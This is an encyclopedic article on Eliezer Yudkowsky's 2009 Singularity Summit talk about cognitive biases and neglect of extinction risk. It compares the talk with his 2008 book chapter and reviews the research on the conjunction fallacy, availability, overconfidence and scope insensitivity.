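# Yudkowsky's Talk "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" (Singularity Summit, 2009)

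## The 2009 talk and the chapter behind it

"Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" is a short talk that the American writer and artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in New York on 4 October 2009. He argued that people neglect the risk of human extinction largely because of errors in judgment that psychologists have measured. He had already covered the psychology at greater length in a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. The talk and the chapter share much of their material and are easy to confuse, but they differ in content and aim.

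In 2009 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had helped found in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Singularity" here means a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. Yudkowsky mainly studied how to make such machines safe. His second subject was human error, according to his speaker biography on the website of Global Catastrophic Risks, a conference held in Oxford in July 2008.

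Yudkowsky took the psychology from the heuristics and biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. A heuristic is a quick method of judgment that usually gives a good approximate answer. A bias is a systematic error in judgment, often one that a heuristic produces. Tversky and Kahneman used eyesight as an illustration. People judge an object to be nearer when they see it sharply, which works well enough in ordinary air but leads them to overestimate distances in haze. Because a bias runs in a predictable direction, it does not cancel out across a population as random mistakes tend to.

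Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives a reason for applying this work to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). He writes that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even reckless or villainous people need a world in which to pursue their goals. So "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake." If he is right, studying how people make mistakes helps explain one of the main causes of catastrophe.

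### Date and place

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on science and technology. MIRI founded it in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's archive page for the series, *Singularity Summit*. The first summit was at Stanford University, and the series stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008. The 2009 summit was the first in New York. Singularity Institute (2009) announced it for 3–4 October in Kaufmann Hall at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. David Orban put attendance at more than 800 in a review that Andy Ross excerpted in *Singularity Summit 2009*.

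Yudkowsky spoke near the end of the second day. *Conference sessions* (2009), a timetable that a prospective attendee posted a few days beforehand, lists his talk at 3:40 on Sunday afternoon, straight after one by Aubrey de Grey, who works on ageing. It then lists a panel with Yudkowsky, de Grey and Thiel at 4:10, with Anna Salamon, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, closing the programme at 4:40. The psychologist Gary Marcus had also spoken about faulty minds earlier that day. The New Atlantis (2009) also places the panel second to last. The podcaster Stephen Euin Cobb (2009), in *October 28, 2009 Episode*, interviewed Yudkowsky at the summit on 4 October.

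MIRI's archive lists the talk under 2009 and has no talk by Yudkowsky under 2008. The same is true of an index on the forum LessWrong, the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. The talk is easy to misdate to 2008 because the chapter came out that year. In July 2008 Yudkowsky also spoke at the Oxford conference, which had the same name as the book containing the chapter, and the organisers of the 2008 summit in San Jose, California, announced him as a speaker.

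The archive has gaps, so it can't prove by itself that Yudkowsky didn't speak in San Jose. For example, it omits a 2009 talk on DNA nanotechnology by Ned Seeman, which the science blogger Razib Khan mentions hearing in his post *Singularity Summit 2009*. But the date of "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" doesn't depend on the archive, because Orban's review, which covers the talk, appeared on 5 October 2009, the day after Yudkowsky gave it.

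### What survives of the talk

MIRI lists an audio file and a transcript of the talk. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on 10 November that most of the summit's videos were online, and the LessWrong index includes this talk among them. MIRI's *Index of Transcripts* (2013) explains that volunteers made the transcripts. In the comments under the LessWrong index, one volunteer describes rewording a different talk to about a third of its length, so the recording is a better source for Yudkowsky's exact phrasing.

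The reconstruction below relies instead on the live report that The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal of technology and society, posted on its blog during the summit. This is the most detailed eyewitness account, but the writer condensed a talk of about twenty minutes, according to a reader's comment, into a few paragraphs. The writer also disliked the talk's manner and conclusion, so the paraphrases may well be harsher than what Yudkowsky said.

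The other notices are much shorter. Khan gave the talk two sentences, saying that most people are stupid and that one should read *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the 1982 anthology of research by Kahneman, Tversky and others. Another attendee wrote in Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* that Yudkowsky "did his usual thing on cognitive biases in humans". Both notices are consistent with the live report but add little to it.

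### The talk in order

Yudkowsky began with irrationality in general. He went quickly through a series of examples, and the one that the writer for The New Atlantis picked out was the conjunction fallacy: rating a detailed event as more probable than a less detailed event that includes it. Probability theory rules this out. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. Each added detail can only lower the probability of a story or leave it where it was, and yet the details often make the story more convincing.

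David Wood's blog post *Influencer* (18 October 2009) repeats one of the talk's examples, Tversky and Kahneman's 1982 study of 115 professional analysts. The date and number match their experiment on forecasters' estimates of the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland, a standard demonstration of the conjunction fallacy. The example suits Yudkowsky's purpose better than most because the people who made the error were professional forecasters.

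He then turned to risk. People misjudge which dangers are large, he said, especially when a danger is slow or not immediately frightening. For example, people wrongly think that homicide kills far more people than stomach cancer does. The example is brief but important to his argument, because causes of death are about as well documented as any risk can be, with many cases every year and published tables that anyone can consult. If people misjudge even these risks, they have little reason to trust their impressions of an event that has never happened.

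That brought Yudkowsky to extinction, and to five obstacles to thinking about it clearly.

The conjunction fallacy came up again, as the first of the five biases. It is a slightly odd fit, because on its face it makes a detailed story of doom seem more likely, while the other four make extinction seem remote, unimportant, or someone else's responsibility. The live report does not cover how Yudkowsky connected it to neglect.

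Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, means valuing a benefit or harm almost the same even when its size changes greatly. Someone with this bias will not feel that the death of everyone is thousands of times worse than the death of a million people, even if they can calculate the ratio.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can remember a human extinction, because it would leave no survivors. A person who relies on memory will therefore put its probability near zero, however high it really is.

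Imaginability is closely related. When people have no memories of a danger to draw on, they rely on what they can picture. They have no memories of dangers from future technology, such as a machine or an organism that does not yet exist, and they also find such dangers hard to picture.

Yudkowsky discussed conformity last, using the example of the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present. With extinction, the idea is presumably that each person sees everyone else carrying on as normal and does the same.

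Yudkowsky ended by asking why the nation spends millions on football and so little on existential threats of every kind. His answer, in the reporter's paraphrase, was that we are crazy. He uses the spending comparison to show that the neglect is real, and the biases to explain it. These are separate claims, because someone could accept the results of every experiment and still think that people who pay for football know what they are doing. The New Atlantis writer made a similar reply on the spot.

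It is hard to tell how much of the talk was about artificial intelligence. Orban wrote in his review that it concerned the "unacceptable downsides" of mishandling artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do), and the Foresight Institute post files it under the same general subject. The live report has nothing on AI beyond the difficulty of imagining future technology. Yudkowsky may have mentioned AI in passing, or two attendees who knew his other work may have made the connection themselves. Either way, the argument as reported applies equally to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

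### The chapter

The ideas were more than three years old by then. On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky emailed an announcement of draft chapters on cognitive biases and AI for a book on global catastrophic risks. He advised anyone reading both to start with the one on biases. That August he posted its section on the conjunction fallacy to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, where Richard Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, quoted and answered it. A fuller draft by Yudkowsky (2006) is dated 31 August. Copies also circulated among friends. The entrepreneur Ben Casnocha had one from Yudkowsky by May 2007, and in *Heuristics and Biases* (2007) he called it the best discussion of the subject he had read. Oxford University Press published the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2008, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The chapter on biases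 is on pages 91–119.

Twenty-nine printed pages hold far more than twenty minutes of speech, and the chapter covers several biases that no eyewitness reports from the stage.

| Bias | In the talk, as The New Atlantis reported it | In the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Yes, as a general example and again as an obstacle to thinking about extinction | Own section |
| Availability | Yes: no one remembers an extinction | Own section |
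| Scope insensitivity | Yes: people cannot fathom the scale | Own section, as "scope neglect" |
| Imaginability | Yes: future technology is hard to imagine | No section of its own |
| Conformity and the bystander effect | Yes | Own section, as "bystander apathy" |
| Overconfidence | Not reported | Own section, with calibration |
| Hindsight bias | Not reported | Own section |
| Anchoring | Not reported | Own section |
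| Affect heuristic | Not reported | Own section |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | Not reported | Own section |
| Black swans (rare events with very large effects, which past experience gives little warning of) | Not reported | Own section |

The chapter also discusses hindsight bias, anchoring and the affect heuristic. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Yudkowsky's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The warning about its seals looks obvious now, but to act on it in advance, NASA would have had to act on every other warning that seemed equally serious. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. The affect heuristic is judging something's risks and benefits by a general good or bad feeling about it,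 so people who like a technology tend to rate it as both useful and safe.

The chapter is also for a different audience. Yudkowsky presents the research there as "highly relevant to assessors of global catastrophic risks", the people who study such dangers and try to estimate their probability. Much of it is a warning to them about their own errors, which could lead them to exaggerate a danger as easily as to miss it. In the talk, according to the live report, he used the same research to explain why society does so little about these dangers. That is a stronger claim. An assessor needs only to know that a bias exists to guard against it, while an explanation of public neglect also requires that the bias operate outside the laboratory, push towards neglect, and be strong enough to matter beside ordinary politics and self-interest.

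The most noticeable difference between the two lists is overconfidence, which the chapter covers but none of the eyewitnesses to the talk mentions. People are overconfident when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies, as when someone claims to be 98 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers and gets forty wrong. The bias would have suited Yudkowsky's argument well, since it bears directly on experts who declare a technology safe. This omission is only weak evidence that he left it out of the talk, because the New Atlantis writer describes him "running through more and more of these examples" without naming them all, and Wood's case of the 115 analysts shows that the live report left out at least one experiment.

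## Errors in judging how likely a catastrophe is

### Availability

Yudkowsky's example of homicide and stomach cancer comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who compared people's estimates of how often various things kill with the real death rates. According to Yudkowsky's chapter, people knew roughly which causes of death are common, but they greatly overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and they thought homicide killed more people than either diabetes or stomach cancer.

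In a 1979 follow-up, Combs and Slovic looked for the source of these errors by counting reports of deaths in two newspapers. People's errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective coverage, at 0.85 and 0.89 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Availability predicts this, since a murder in the news is easier to remember than an unreported death from diabetes. But the correlation doesn't prove that availability is the cause, because readers may treat coverage as evidence of how common something is without recalling any particular case.

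A word experiment better isolates the effect of memory. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a minute to list seven-letter words of a given form. The students listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many words of each form would appear in four pages of a novel. Their median estimates were 13.4 for words ending in "-ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

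Floods are a closer parallel to extinction because they can cause losses larger than any that people remember. Yudkowsky notes that people refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidized and priced far below what the risk would justify. In 1962 Kates described people on flood plains as "prisoners of their experience", who treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they need to worry about. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing small floods, which leads people to take fewer precautions. According to a 1978 study by Burton and colleagues, the average yearly damage then goes up. In a hypothetical case, replacing a $10 million flood every five years with a $200 million flood every fifty years would raise the average yearly damage from $2 million to $4 million.

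Yudkowsky extends this to extinction, which nobody remembers. The closest event he mentions is the eruption of Toba in about 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand human survivors, but it happened long before writing was invented.

This is a reasonable extrapolation, but none of these studies covered judgments about extinction, and the results on causes of death are mixed. People overestimated rare causes when they were newsworthy. Extinction also gets plenty of publicity, mostly in fiction, and Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists bring up the *Terminator* films as though they were historical cases. A film can make a danger easy to picture, which weakens his point in the talk about imaginability, at least for dangers that make good films. Availability would therefore lead people to pay too little attention to undramatic dangers and possibly too much to cinematic ones.

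### The conjunction fallacy

In the best-known test of whether people follow the rule that P(A and B) ≤ P(A), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85 per cent chose it.

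Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the habit of judging probability by how well something fits a description or stereotype. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

The obvious objection is that people misunderstood the question. Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, argued that in ordinary conversation "Linda is a bank teller", placed beside the other option, suggests that she is not a feminist. On that reading there is no error. Tversky and Kahneman had expected this objection and tried several other versions of the question:

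| Version of the Linda question | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 36% |

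People make the error in every version, but much less often when the wording or the task makes the logic clearer. This suggests misunderstanding explains some of the original 85 per cent, though probably not all.

### Does the dice bet answer the critics?

Yudkowsky's main reply in the chapter is an experiment that uses neither the word "probable" nor the word "and". Students chose one of three colour sequences, RGRRR, GRGRRR or GRRRRR, for a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would win $25 if their sequence came up consecutively anywhere in 20 rolls. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose GRGRRR. This is a mistake, because GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green in front, so RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does.

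The size of the mistake is easy to work out. Each roll is green with probability 2/3 and red with probability 1/3, so the chances on any particular stretch of rolls are

RGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 2/243, or about 0.82 per cent

GRGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3)² = 4/729, or about 0.55 per cent.

In twenty rolls, the shorter sequence can start at 16 places and the longer one at 15. After correcting for the chance that a sequence appears more than once, RGRRR comes up in about 12.5 per cent of games and GRGRRR in about 8.1 per cent. Choosing the more popular GRGRRR therefore reduces the chance of winning by about a third and loses roughly a dollar per game on average. People prefer it because it has a higher share of greens, and the die is mostly green.

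Loosemore tried the bet himself and also picked GRGRRR. He said he had been in a hurry, looked at the proportions of green and red, and missed that one sequence was shorter. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, answered that judging by the proportions is exactly what psychologists mean by representativeness.

Yudkowsky is right about that, and the bet shows that the error can happen without ambiguous wording. But it can't show how much of the Linda result comes from wording. People also accepted the correct argument more readily for the dice than for Linda. Few of the students whom Tversky and Kahneman interviewed about the dice had noticed that one sequence contained the other, but when another group saw the argument spelled out, 76 per cent accepted it. In the Linda problem, 65 per cent preferred the bad argument, that she resembles a feminist bank teller more.

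Psychologists have argued over this in print for decades. The best-known critic, Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that such "biases are not biases". Much of the dispute is about frequencies. People make the error far less often when asked how many people in a group fit each description, an effect that Tversky and Kahneman first reported. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that judgments of frequency can be badly biased too. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) then reported an adversarial collaboration on the Linda problem, in which researchers who disagreed designed the experiments together and still disagreed at the end.

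Maguire and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, distinguish pure chance, where one roll of a die gives you no information about the next, from everyday uncertainty, where each event can change what you believe about the world. Forecasts of catastrophe involve everyday uncertainty, so the result of the dice bet may not apply to them.

Tversky and Kahneman's study of 103 doctors is better evidence here than the dice. It tested experts on realistic uncertainty in their own field. One question described a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and the doctors ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than "partial paralysis". Across the problems that put both kinds of option side by side, they made this error 91 per cent of the time on average. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had read the options, and 60 said they had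 taken each symptom to be one among several, which rules out Loosemore's reading.

In his 2007 essay *Conjunction controversy or how they nail it down*, Yudkowsky also relied on the doctors and called the standard interpretation "nearly absolutely nailed down". Collins (2019) excerpts the essay at length in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. Yudkowsky's description seems fair for the existence of the error, which psychologists still reproduce reliably, but too strong for its cause.

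### Forecasts of the future

In the forecasting study that Yudkowsky cited on stage, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high.

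The New Atlantis blogger who watched the talk called the conjunction fallacy a "ridiculous example", because plausible does not mean probable. The blogger wrote that people are more willing to believe something happened when they hear a reason for it, and that this is rational because effects have causes. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is similar. An invasion would make a diplomatic break likely, and they suggest that this high conditional probability raised the forecasters' estimates for the two events together. But the forecasters were giving probabilities on a numerical scale, and most of them did this sort of work professionally. The blogger's point explains their error but does not make their answers more accurate.

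Loosemore's objection to a similar question about floods was better. One group of students gave an average probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. Another group gave 3.1 per cent to a California earthquake that causes such a flood. Loosemore suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed the earthquake would cause the flood and estimated only the chance of a deadly earthquake. He offered this as a possibility that needed testing.

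If he is right, the students overlooked a cause but may otherwise have handled the probabilities sensibly. Even so, someone estimating the chance that humanity will go extinct this century would leave out every danger that didn't come to mind, and so would probably give too low a number.

### One scenario and many routes

Yudkowsky makes a related point about adding up risks. Suppose seven independent events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all seven happen is

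0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

Now suppose seven independent events each have a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

The second outcome is slightly more likely, but people tend to guess too high for the first and too low for the second.

Extinction is like the second case, a disjunction, because any one of several disasters would be enough. But a single story about extinction is a conjunction. For a virus to kill everyone, for example, someone has to make and release it, it has to spread before anyone can contain it, and it has to reach even the most isolated communities. A critic may well be right that this story is unlikely, but that covers only one of the ways extinction could happen.

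People may also pay too much for protection against one vivid danger. In a 1993 study by Johnson and colleagues, business students due to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, a second $13.90 for the flights both ways, and a third only $7.44 for the whole trip. Yudkowsky worries that people will likewise fund a defence against one country's weapons before a more useful defence against the same weapons from anywhere.

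The chapter also links the conjunction fallacy to neglect of risks. Detailed reassurances can be as persuasive as detailed prophecies. Someone may say a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one would be fatal. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent.

This depends on how the safeguards work. If any one of the five can prevent disaster, all of them have to fail for it to happen, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The psychological research doesn't establish which kind of system is in place. The total risk can also be small even when there are many routes to disaster, since seven dangers of one in a million each add up to about seven in a million. The dangers are probably not independent, because a world war could set off several at once. With seven 10 per cent risks, the chance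 of at least one occurring ranges from 10 per cent, if they always occur together, to 70 per cent, if no two ever do.

### Overconfidence

The chapter cites a study that Alpert and Raiffa published in 1982 as evidence of overconfidence. People estimated quantities such as total US egg production by giving a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true value. About 2 per cent of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6 per cent did. Asking another group for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values didn't help much, as 38 per cent still fell outside. Training helped more. After one group received feedback on its first answers and a long explanation of the problem, its misses fell from 34 per cent to 19 per cent, still far above 2 per cent.

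Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found something similar in 1977, when they had people pick the more common of two causes of death and give odds that they were right. People did reasonably well at odds up to 3 to 1. Beyond that, their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy:

| Odds people gave | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
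| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% or more | 90% |

Experts make these errors too. In a 1976 study, seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained the actual height.

Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert gives million-to-one odds against a disaster without hard data or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He says this is not an exact conversion, but even as a rough guide, the risk it implies seems much too high. People in the 1977 study chose between two causes of death, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Most suggested ways for the world to end start out far less likely than that. If experts dismissed 1,000 of them at a million to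 one and the true odds were 20 to 1, about 48 would be real.

A weaker version of his argument holds up better. Suppose an expert puts a disaster at one in a million, but you think there is a 5 per cent chance that the expert's reasoning is wrong, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. Your overall estimate should be

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000. That is fifty times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong. The result depends heavily on the one in a thousand, which the research on overconfidence can't supply.

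The same reasoning lowers the estimate of someone who is 99 per cent sure of doom. Overconfidence is a reason to trust extreme estimates less in either direction, so correcting for it raises the estimated risk of extinction only for people who began by confidently dismissing that risk. Overconfidence alone doesn't show that people underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky's own example is of being too confident that something would happen. He once gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By the time of the chapter he called this "complete gibberish", because he had no basis for such a precise forecast.

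People tend to underestimate how long their plans will take. In 1994 Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they expected and seven days longer than their worst-case prediction. If the people in charge of dangerous technologies plan their safety work the same way, it will tend to finish late.

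### What people say when asked about extinction

Lichtenstein's team could check people's answers against death records, but there are no such records for extinction. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out that analysts usually estimate a risk by counting how often the event has happened. This is how they calculate that an American has a 1 in 8 million chance of dying in a flood each year. Analysts can't use this method for an event that has never happened.

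Surveys show that people's estimates of the probability of human extinction depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

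Anchoring probably explains much of this gap. People asked for a percentage tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, while those given lightning strikes as an example think of much smaller ones. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, it is hard to tell which mattered more. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected experts to be less affected, since most had already thought about the subject. The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a more general problem, which is that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero but tend to overestimate them when asked.

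The answer format may also affect surveys about AI, though its effect is harder to isolate there. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), AI researchers could write in any number for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median was 5 per cent. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), audience members at Harvard answered a similar question by choosing from ranges, and their median before the event was in the 40–60 per cent range. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and answered more than two years later, so the ranges are only one possible reason for the gap.

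These results complicate Yudkowsky's claim that people underestimate extinction. The graduates' 5 per cent was close to the experts' median of 6 per cent and higher than the 1 per cent from superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The same people's other answer, 1 in 15 million, would mean that the public enormously underestimates the risk compared with either group's estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters debate these risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

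## Errors in judging the stakes, and failure to act

### Scope insensitivity

Someone could accurately estimate how likely extinction is and still neglect the risk if they didn't grasp how much worse extinction would be than a smaller disaster. Scope insensitivity would have that effect. The experiments below come from Yudkowsky's chapter.

The best-known experiment is about birds. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired economists to test contingent valuation, a method that uses surveys of what people would pay to put a price on things nobody buys or sells. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) told shoppers at two Atlanta malls that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil. They asked how much each shopper's household would pay every year, through higher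 prices, for nets to cover the ponds. Three groups read the same questionnaire, except that the number of birds was different for each group.

| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The third group valued each bird at about a ninetieth of what the first group did. William Desvousges later wrote that this surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

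Some features of the survey make the result less damning. Each person saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". Someone who cares more about the bird population than about individual birds could reasonably see all three as minor. The groups were also fairly small. The averages in the main statistical model were $59, $59 and $71, and the researchers calculated that the $12 difference would have been statistically significant if the groups had been at least twice as large. Still, $12 is a very small increase for a hundred times as many birds.

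Yudkowsky also cites a study of human deaths. In 1995 Carson and Mitchell reported that when they raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23, or about fourfold. If payment rises as a fixed power *b* of the risk, then

*b* = ln 4 / ln 600 ≈ 0.22,

and a tenfold increase in risk raises the payment by only about 65 per cent. If people's sense of tragedy followed the same curve, the deaths of all 6.8 billion people alive in 2009 would feel about seven times as bad as the deaths of one million. The true ratio is 6,800. The study can't support an extrapolation that large, but this is roughly the error that Yudkowsky had in mind.

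### Is it really a mistake?

Psychologists and economists have explained these results in several ways. Kahneman and colleagues argued in 1999 that people picture a typical case, such as an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The number of birds adds a little to that feeling but doesn't multiply it. Kahneman and Knetsch suggested in 1992 that people are buying moral satisfaction, a "warm glow" whose price depends on the person and not on the birds. In the same year, Harrison proposed that people have a set amount they are willing to spend on "the environment" and give that amount in answer to any question about it.

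Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal to Yudkowsky's argument. If people respond to a single image, they misjudge how bad a large disaster is. But someone who gives a fixed sum to good causes may understand that 200,000 dead birds are worse than 2,000. The drinking-water study is more useful because people pay for safer water partly to protect themselves, which neither a warm glow nor a charity budget explains very well. But a payment that kept pace with the risk would have risen to about $2,300, and many households would have balked at that whatever they thought of the danger.

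Economists who use these surveys reject the idea that insensitivity is normal. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson argued that typical surveys probably don't have this problem. He also noted that Exxon had sponsored much of the critics' research, and that Desvousges and Kahneman had testified for oil and chemical companies before an expert panel on the method. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists on the bird study, says Exxon had no influence on its design. In 1993 the expert panel recommended that surveys pass a "scope test", in which people asked about greater damage have to offer more money to prevent it than a separate group asked about less damage.

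Survey design has improved since then. Many researchers now let each person compare several levels of damage, and Boyle cites a study in which this made people more sensitive to scope. But the problem remains. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) analysed what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and its baseline result was ambiguous.

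The economists and Yudkowsky are mostly talking about different things. A survey passes the scope test if people will pay even slightly more for a larger benefit. Yudkowsky complains that people's concern grows far too slowly as the stakes rise. The drinking-water survey fits both positions, since payments clearly rose with the risk, but far more slowly. So the economists have a good answer to the flat result for birds, but not to his broader point. What a household will pay is also a poor measure of how bad people think extinction would be, and it is better to ask them directly.

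### How people think about extinction

In the chapter, Yudkowsky suggests that, beyond scope insensitivity, extinction puts people into a different way of thinking. The worst catastrophes in recorded history killed tens of millions. When people hear of something much larger, he writes, they treat it as belonging to a "separate magisterium" of myths, novels and films. People who would never hurt a child will say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He argues that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so the phrase "human extinction" doesn't make them think of the deaths of their own family and friends. He presents this only as a personal observation and calls for experiments, since there were none on the subject.

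Psychologists have since run some. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78 per cent of a US sample thought human extinction would be bad. They then tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes:

- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people
- C: a catastrophe that kills everyone.

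Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers asked those people which difference was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. Parfit thought it was the second, because only C destroys humanity's whole future. Most participants disagreed, though changes to the scenario moved many of them:

| Version of the scenario | Chose B to C, UK | Chose B to C, US |
|---|---|---|
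| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants eventually live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most participants' answer in the first row matches a simple count of the dead, so it need not reflect scope insensitivity. With eight billion people alive, going from A to B kills 6.4 billion and going from B to C kills another 1.6 billion. The second difference is greater only if the loss of future generations counts for a lot, or if the end of the species is bad in itself. Someone can reject those moral views without making a mistake about numbers.

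Still, many people seem not to have considered that survivors could go on to a long future, since a short reminder of this roughly doubled the share who chose B to C. But even with the reminder, half the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first difference was greater. Among people who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause, 24 of 28 chose B to C without the reminder. That is a small sample, but it suggests that part of the disagreement over extinction is about how much the future matters.

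In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. So the attitude Yudkowsky described exists, but most people don't share it.

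In one US sample, 92 per cent said humanity could take steps to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, and 63 per cent agreed that this should be society's "very highest priority". But when another US sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Asked how likely extinction this century would have to be to deserve first place, Americans gave a median of 30 per cent and Chinese participants 40 per cent. These thresholds are very high, since with eight billion people alive, even a 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the 60 million that Yudkowsky gives for the Second World War.

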